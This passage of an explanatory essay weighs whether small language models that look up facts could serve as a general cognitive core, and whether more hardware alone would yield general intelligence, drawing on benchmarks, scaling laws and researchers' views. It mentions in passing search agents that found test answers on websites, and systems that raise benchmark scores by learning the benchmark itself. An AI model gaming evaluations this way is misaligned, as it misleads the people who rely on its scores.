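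These networks show that a few million parameters can carry out quite intricate procedures, and that a small network can learn them without copying a large one. But they need further training to store each new puzzle's rule in their weights, whereas a cognitive core would have to learn the rule in working memory. They also can't read a question in English or decide what to look up. This makes them poor evidence that 7 million parameters are enough for a general core, although a general system could perhaps train such networks as tools.

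### Training a small model without a large one

Nearly all good small language models learn from larger ones through *distillation*. Ordinary training shows a model one correct next word at a time. If "The sky is" continues with "blue", the model gets no sign that "grey" would have been a better guess than "seventeen". A large model can supply a probability for every word, perhaps 70 per cent for "blue" and 15 per cent for "grey". As Goedecke explains, each example then gives the small model much more information.

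By Goedecke's figures, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44 per cent on a common test of school and university subjects, while a later model from Google's Gemma family, with 3 billion, scored about 65 per cent. Distillation accounts for only part of this improvement, since the data and training methods also got better. Karpathy expects his core to learn from a much better model too, and expects large models to select its training data.

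If so, people would have to build a large model before they could have a small one. This resembles the difference between the existence claim and the learning claim. A set of a billion weights that reasons well may exist even if no training that starts from a random network of that size would find it. But companies' use of distillation doesn't show that a large teacher is necessary, because they would use it even if it only saved them money.

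*Co-LMLM* (2026) tries a different way of keeping facts out of the weights. It moves factual phrases into an external index during training, and the model learns when to retrieve one and how to query for it. The model therefore gets little training in storing these facts, which is closer to what Karpathy wants than removing them later. But someone still has to decide which phrases count as facts, and those phrases may include Goedecke's examples.

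### Small and large models with the same tools

The most practical test gives both models access to the web. In *Glasseek*, Cong Pang, Jiaqi Su and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on questions whose vague clues together identify one obscure thing, so a single search rarely finds it. When an agent's context fills up, the same model writes a summary and continues from that. Training rewards the search and not the summary, so the agent learns to work with a condensed memory. Pang and colleagues also blocked websites containing the test answers, because agents had been finding the answers there.

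*LiteResearcher* (2026) describes another search agent, with 4 billion parameters. These are some of the results for both, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Test | Small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, obscure facts on the web | Glasseek 9B: 61.6 | Gemini 3 Pro: 59.2; Claude Opus 4.5: 67.8 |
| Seal-0, conflicting or misleading sources | Glasseek 9B: 50.0 | GPT-5.2: 42.3 |
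| LiveBrowseComp, facts from the past 90 days | Glasseek 9B: 31.3 | GPT-5.2: 28 |
| Xbench-DS, searches in Chinese | LiteResearcher 4B: 78.0 | GPT-5, high reasoning: 77.8 |

A model with 9 billion parameters can compete with the best large models of late 2025 at finding facts. But the comparison is between a specialised model and general-purpose ones that were almost a year old when it appeared, and a different harness can change a score by more than these margins. The small model's training also relied on a strong model to help check the questions. The 4-billion-parameter agent did much worse on BrowseComp, scoring below 30 per cent without extra memory management. Such searches often run to more than 20 web pages, which filled its context of 128,000 tokens.

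*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much large models rely on what they already know when they search. Without tools, one model answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. In every model the study examined, more than half of the search queries began from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had found. When the experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working, average accuracy fell to 6.2 per cent, from 26.1 per cent without tools, because the models abandoned correct guesses they couldn't confirm.

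This is the best evidence here for Lenat and Feigenbaum, since knowledge evidently helps a searcher decide where to look. It doesn't show that the knowledge has to be in the weights from the start. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4 per cent of BrowseComp questions from memory, gained another 49.4 points by searching, and finished 3 points behind the model that answered the most from memory. On questions about the past 90 days, every model scored below 2 per cent without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though people needed about the same effort for both sets. The small Glasseek model dropped by 30 points, about as much as the large ones, although it has less knowledge stored in its weights.

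Lookup closes less of the gap between small and large models when the task is to understand a subject, not just find a fact. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested several models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Access to the research literature raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to about 49, still below the top four models. GPT-5.4 gained much less, presumably because it already knew more of the material. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared six pairs of models, each pair from one company, on 3,076 medical questions. The smaller model trailed by 8.7 points on average, but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA, a test that normally supplies a research abstract with each question. Size was not the only factor, since one model with 9 billion parameters came within 2.8 points of the largest model in its family, while an older one with 8 billion scored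 far lower.

A small model given the right text may still fail to use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models passages containing the answers to questions they had previously got wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 14.6 per cent correctly, one with 1.5 billion answered 10 per cent, and one with 360 million answered none. The scoring required an exact match, which penalises correct answers worded differently, and the much better results of the search agents suggest that training can fix much of the problem. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that good retrieval brings small models close to large ones on questions with a citable answer, but that long or noisy texts harm small models more, and that size still matters for complex reasoning.

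Some knowledge is also hard to look up because a searcher doesn't know what to search for. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested models on riddles from many cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4 per cent, while no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer solved more than 10.4 per cent. Giving GPT-5.5 web search lowered its score by 11.8 points. Searching for a riddle's words tends to bring up their most familiar associations, and good riddles are written so that those associations mislead. For example, to solve one Kenyan riddle in Swahili, a model had to name the home of the Lunatic Express, but several models named the railway itself.

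Karpathy's core would also have to detect when it lacks a fact. *Evolve* (2026) considers small models too unreliable at this, so its design always consults an external store before the model answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) instead trains a small model to detect when it needs a missing fact rather than more thinking. The model can then query one of several outside models of increasing strength and cost, which receive only the query and not the whole problem. Of these systems, it is the closest to a cognitive core that handles gaps in its own knowledge, but it uses larger models as its reference library.

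## Whether more hardware alone is enough

People who say that only hardware is missing may mean one of three things. In the *capacity version*, computers are large and fast enough, or soon will be, to run the right program if someone had it. In the *known-methods version*, existing methods would produce general intelligence on bigger machines. In the *discovery version*, existing methods may fall short, but more hardware would make better ones easy to find.

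The capacity version is weaker than the hardware claim, because the program may still be missing. The known-methods version is the full hardware claim. AIXItl comes close to satisfying it on a computer of unlimited speed, so the open question is whether it holds for computers that people could build.

### Enough power to run the right program

The best-known estimate of the power required comes from a roboticist, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

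100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's processing power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. He expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. In a comment published with the article, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual because it is flat and highly specialised. He instead counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

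An Nvidia H100, a processor released in 2022 for training neural networks, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. That is ten times Moravec's estimate for speed but less than a thousandth of his estimate for memory. A data centre with a few thousand of these processors exceeds both of Moravec's estimates and Sandberg's estimate for speed. If either man was roughly right, the capacity version is already true, at least for large data centres.

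John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In his view, if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He compared chess programming to what genetics would have been if researchers had bred fruit flies for racing. Chess programs won by examining enormous numbers of positions, and people learned little from them about how a human player manages with so few.

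The idea of a small control supports McCarthy at least as well as it supports the hardware claim. The PDP-10, which many AI researchers used in the 1970s, could address 2¹⁸ words of 36 bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. That is almost four times Smith's lower estimate from cell chemistry, 300 kilobytes for a whole human. If the right program is that short, people had room for it in 1976 but were unable to find it. Faster machines help a blind search very little, since a thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten bits to the length of program it can reach.

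A short program may still run very slowly, and it needs room for what it learns. Landauer's estimate of an adult's memory, 10⁹ bits, is about a hundred times the PDP-10's main memory. Moravec also thought McCarthy's position was much less plausible for the senses than for reasoning. In *ripples and puddles* he pointed out that eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough by itself to overwhelm the computers of the time.

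### A test in slow motion

The two sides had already argued about this in 1976. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) calculated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. He also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, but that machines were too slow to run them. This was an early form of the known-methods version.

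An unsigned reply in McCarthy's computer files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), calls Moravec's claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but accepts that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

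The reply also proposes a test. If speed is the only thing missing, a slow computer should still be able to do the task, given more time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would take about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have demonstrated it on one picture.

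This is a good test of a finished program, and no AI program of 1976 could have passed it. But it works less well for a program that has to learn. At 160,000 seconds each, a million training pictures would have taken about 5,000 years, and researchers would have had to repeat the training whenever they changed the method. Someone could therefore have written down a working learning method and had no way to show that it worked.

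### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument for the known-methods version is Gwern Branwen's 2020 online essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Its *strong scaling hypothesis* is that once people find a network design they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, simply training larger and larger networks on enough varied data will produce more sophisticated behaviour. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

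Branwen wrote the essay after OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but had a similar design. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen explains this by competition inside the network between memorised answers and general procedures. Storing many separate sums takes less of the network's capacity than storing a procedure for addition. But the internet contains too many sums to store, so with enough data the procedure needs less capacity to predict them. Further training on many slightly different procedures then favours a general ability to learn new ones.

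On this account, text prediction leads to understanding in stages. A model first learns how common each letter is, then words, then which words go together, and what remains is harder to learn. Knowing that Janelle is a woman helps predict "she" instead of "he" in a sentence about her, but improves the average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character. Avoiding mistakes about cause and effect, or about who is still alive in a story, improves it even less. People need about 0.7 bits per character. By this argument, a model that predicted equally well would have to understand nearly everything they do.

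Branwen admits finding this unconvincing for years. Many methods, including AIXI, are universal in theory but useless in practice, and predicting text might have been another. The same concern applies to this whole subject. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the improvement cost about $5 million.

In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet does far worse on tests and real tasks. People may still be better at predicting the tokens that matter. A low average prediction error is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding than the earlier essay assumed.

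### What scaling laws predict

*Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a network's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred language models:

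L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, one arising from the model's limited size and the other from its limited data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

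Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, checked the fit in 2024 by reconstructing the data from a published graph. The original exponents did not fit those data well. Margins of error as narrow as the stated ones would also have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit changes the estimate of how much more computation would halve the reducible loss.

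Halving A / N^α requires increasing N by a factor of 2^(1/α), and halving B / D^β requires increasing D by a factor of 2^(1/β). Doing both multiplies the computation by the product of these factors.

| | Original fit, 2022 | Replication, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Loss that always remains, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Increase in parameters | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Increase in data | 11.9 times | 6.6 times |
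| Increase in computation | 91 times | 49 times |

On the better estimate, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much computation, and halving it twice takes about 2,400 times as much. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The replicated formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so 50 times the computation would lower the total loss by just 4 per cent. That may still be a large gain in ability if Branwen is right about the value of the last few bits, but the formula doesn't measure ability.

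Under the same formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss consists of 0.082 from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. Even unlimited hardware, used to train an infinitely large model on the same text, would remove only the first part, which is a little over half. Reducing the loss further would require more text or a way to learn more from the same text. Repeating the text helps for a few passes and then much less.

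The supply of text is also limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and three successive halvings from Chinchilla's level would require about 400 trillion. Kolmogorov complexity points to a similar limit, since a machine cannot compute facts about the world that neither its program nor its input contains. Developers can also train models on data that other models generate, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

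Earlier forecasts used a formula without the constant E:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Branwen used it to predict that a thousand times GPT-3's computation would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. The essay's claim that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3 seems to be a mistake, because 3.3 is a figure in logarithms to base 2 and 1.73 is one in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter, and the two models faced different test texts.

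### Growth in computation and in efficiency

Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At a factor of 4.5 a year, a fiftyfold increase takes about two and a half years. Much of this growth came from buying more processors and running them for longer, so it depends on money as well as better chips.

Training methods improved at the same time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012, an almost threefold gain in efficiency each year. In late 2025 Aaron Scher argued that the yearly gain might be about 60-fold when measured by the computation a later model needs to match an earlier one's ability. That measure can include gains from better data and from copying larger models, so the two estimates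 aren't quite comparable.

The gap between the two estimates of efficiency growth matters a lot for the known-methods version. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined gain is 13.5-fold, and computation accounts for 58 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 60-fold, computation accounts for only 27 per cent. On the higher estimate, most of the progress that people credit to hardware came from better methods and data.

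Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that such a division can mislead. They removed improvements made since 2012 from small models, one at a time. The ones they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and other known improvements might add another factor of ten at most. Earlier estimates had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain when they measured how the gains change with scale. Most of that came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. A new method and more hardware can therefore produce a much larger gain together than either does separately.

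GPT-5 was better at most tasks than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train it. OpenAI had put more of its effort into *post-training*, the stage after text prediction in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems. Epoch AI thought that post-training offered quicker gains for the moment, but expected GPT-6 to use more computation again.

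### What today's methods may leave out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, was one of the first to bet on scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the ideas for deep learning were all there already, and that people had lacked data, computing power and the conviction that existing methods would work. His view had changed by November 2025, when he told Patel in an interview that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning.

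Sutskever predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what the models can do. That increase would cut the reducible loss by 56 per cent, according to the replicated formula. He was more concerned about generalization, because models that did very well on tests still failed at practical work in ways that puzzled him. He later added that scaling would keep improving models, but something important would still be missing. He did not say what it was, so nobody else can test the claim yet.

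Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, raised a more specific objection in another interview with Patel in 2025. He said that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world against which their answers can be judged right or wrong, and they don't keep learning while people use them. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

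Patel put this view to Karpathy, who thought a single algorithm that learns everything from scratch would be wonderful but doubted that it exists. Animals do not learn that way, he said, because evolution builds a lot into them. He sees training on internet text as a poor but practical substitute for evolution. Patel replied that evolution mostly supplies a method for finding knowledge, whereas training on text supplies the knowledge too. More hardware alone would not be enough on either Sutton's or Karpathy's view, since Sutton wants a different learning method and Karpathy thinks parts of the system are still missing.

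François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, and averaged over many tasks,

intelligence ~ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

for a given level of skill. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. More hardware lets a system get through more rounds, and so it can increase skill without any increase in intelligence. *A General Theory of Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion. Wang argues there that once a computer has enough knowledge and resources for a problem, ordinary computation can solve it and no intelligence is needed.

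But hardware can also make learning more efficient. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* reports that larger networks consistently learn more from each example than smaller ones. Still, people seem to learn from far less data than language models do, which the essay describes as an unsolved puzzle. It argues that richer sensory data probably doesn't explain the difference, because most of what people see and hear is repetitive, and deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability.

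An older forecast, *larger language models may disappoint you*, said that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Sceptics now have to explain why, in 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and, with OpenAI's harness, usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. A system that could only repeat what people had written would not play unfamiliar games this well.

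Sutton can reply that Astra's learning was temporary, since it left the weights unchanged. Chollet's formula also counts everything Astra had absorbed in training as prior knowledge or experience, and nobody knows how to compare that with what evolution gave people. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that a language model can learn a new task efficiently while running, which many critics had doubted.

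These results are weaker evidence for the known-methods version than they seem. The scores do not separate the effect of more computation from that of better training, and the gap between Astra's two harnesses came from how the software managed its memory. The scaling hypothesis has been much more successful than its early critics expected. But the companies that followed it also added reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and tools, so their success does not show that the methods of 2020 would have been enough.

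### Hardware as a way to find better methods

In 1976 Moravec argued mainly for the discovery version. He compared AI to flight, which is extremely difficult with a weak engine but possible even for a roof shingle with enough power. Engineers improved wings most effectively after they had some experience with bad aeroplanes. Moravec thought faster computers would similarly let researchers try methods that were still impractical, compare them by experiment and build on the results. The first programs would be clumsy, but they would help people write better ones.

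Moravec's later article adds a historical argument. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec, the machines available to AI researchers stayed at around a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank and more researchers had to share them. From 1990 the power of these machines doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work well. The methods also changed. Text-reading programs of the late 1980s used programmers' hand-written descriptions of parts of letters, while those on machines ten times faster learned the shapes from examples.

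The economist Robin Hanson questioned what this history proves. The fields that improved along with computers, such as chess and speech recognition, were ones many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Researchers who chose other fields thought their programs lacked knowledge, which a faster machine does not supply. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power determines the rate of progress, it would be best to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

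Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers on ordinary machines would get powerful enough hardware in year 20, and ten researchers sharing the whole budget would get it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He conceded that with a sudden, very large increase in computing power, something other than computing power would limit progress. So even the strongest advocate of hardware did not think it was enough without many people experimenting. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked the most important number, how many trials a discovery takes.

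Sutton's defence of computation also fits the discovery version best. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. He says that adding researchers' knowledge of a subject helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from searching or learning on a larger scale. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that the contents of a mind are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

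Sutton's argument is close to the idea of a small control that fills a large memory, but he does not claim that hardware is all that is missing. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation, without saying that anyone has the right learning method yet. His 2025 criticism of language models is consistent with this, since he regards their dependence on human writing as another way of building in human knowledge.

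Human ideas played a larger part in Sutton's examples than he allows in his summary. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, but Moravec reports that it also had scoring rules tuned with the help of grandmasters and a large database of openings and endings. Sutton's own account makes clear that people also had to invent the methods that won in speech and vision, even though computation favoured those methods over others.

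Go bears on the disagreement between Sutton and McCarthy. McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and attributed it to a missing mechanism: people divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. The programs that eventually beat the best players used large-scale search and learning, without anyone programming this mechanism into them. Sutton was therefore right about how the breakthrough would come. McCarthy may still have been right that good play needs little computation once a program has the right mechanisms. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. But it learned from billions of evaluations by a conventional chess program, so producing this efficient player first took heavy computation.

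Hardware also helps discovery, according to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, because researchers with small computers cannot see an advantage that a method shows only at large scale. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1976 could not have found out that it was better than the alternatives. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen attributes a similar view to DeepMind and calls it the *weak scaling hypothesis*. On this account, the company regarded computing power as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms", but people would still have to invent and refine those algorithms one at a time.

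Computation can also go into the wrong experiments. Around 2016 Karpathy worked on Universe, an OpenAI project to train agents that use a keyboard and mouse. In his interview with Patel, he says it came far too early. An agent that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and he thinks more computation would have been wasted on it. Such agents became practical only when people could build them from language models already trained on text. The missing step was the idea of training a language model first, although doing so took a great deal of hardware.

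If the new 3-SAT algorithm survives review, computers will have begun to do some of the inventing as well. That would be the best evidence so far for the discovery version, and it fits Altman's answer that he would spend a thousandfold increase in computing power on AI research. However, a computer can check a proof about 3-SAT. A search for better learning methods needs an equally reliable test of general intelligence, and researchers have only benchmarks, on which a system can score higher by learning the benchmark itself. If the test is poor, faster hardware will speed up the search for methods that pass it, whether or not those methods are better at learning.
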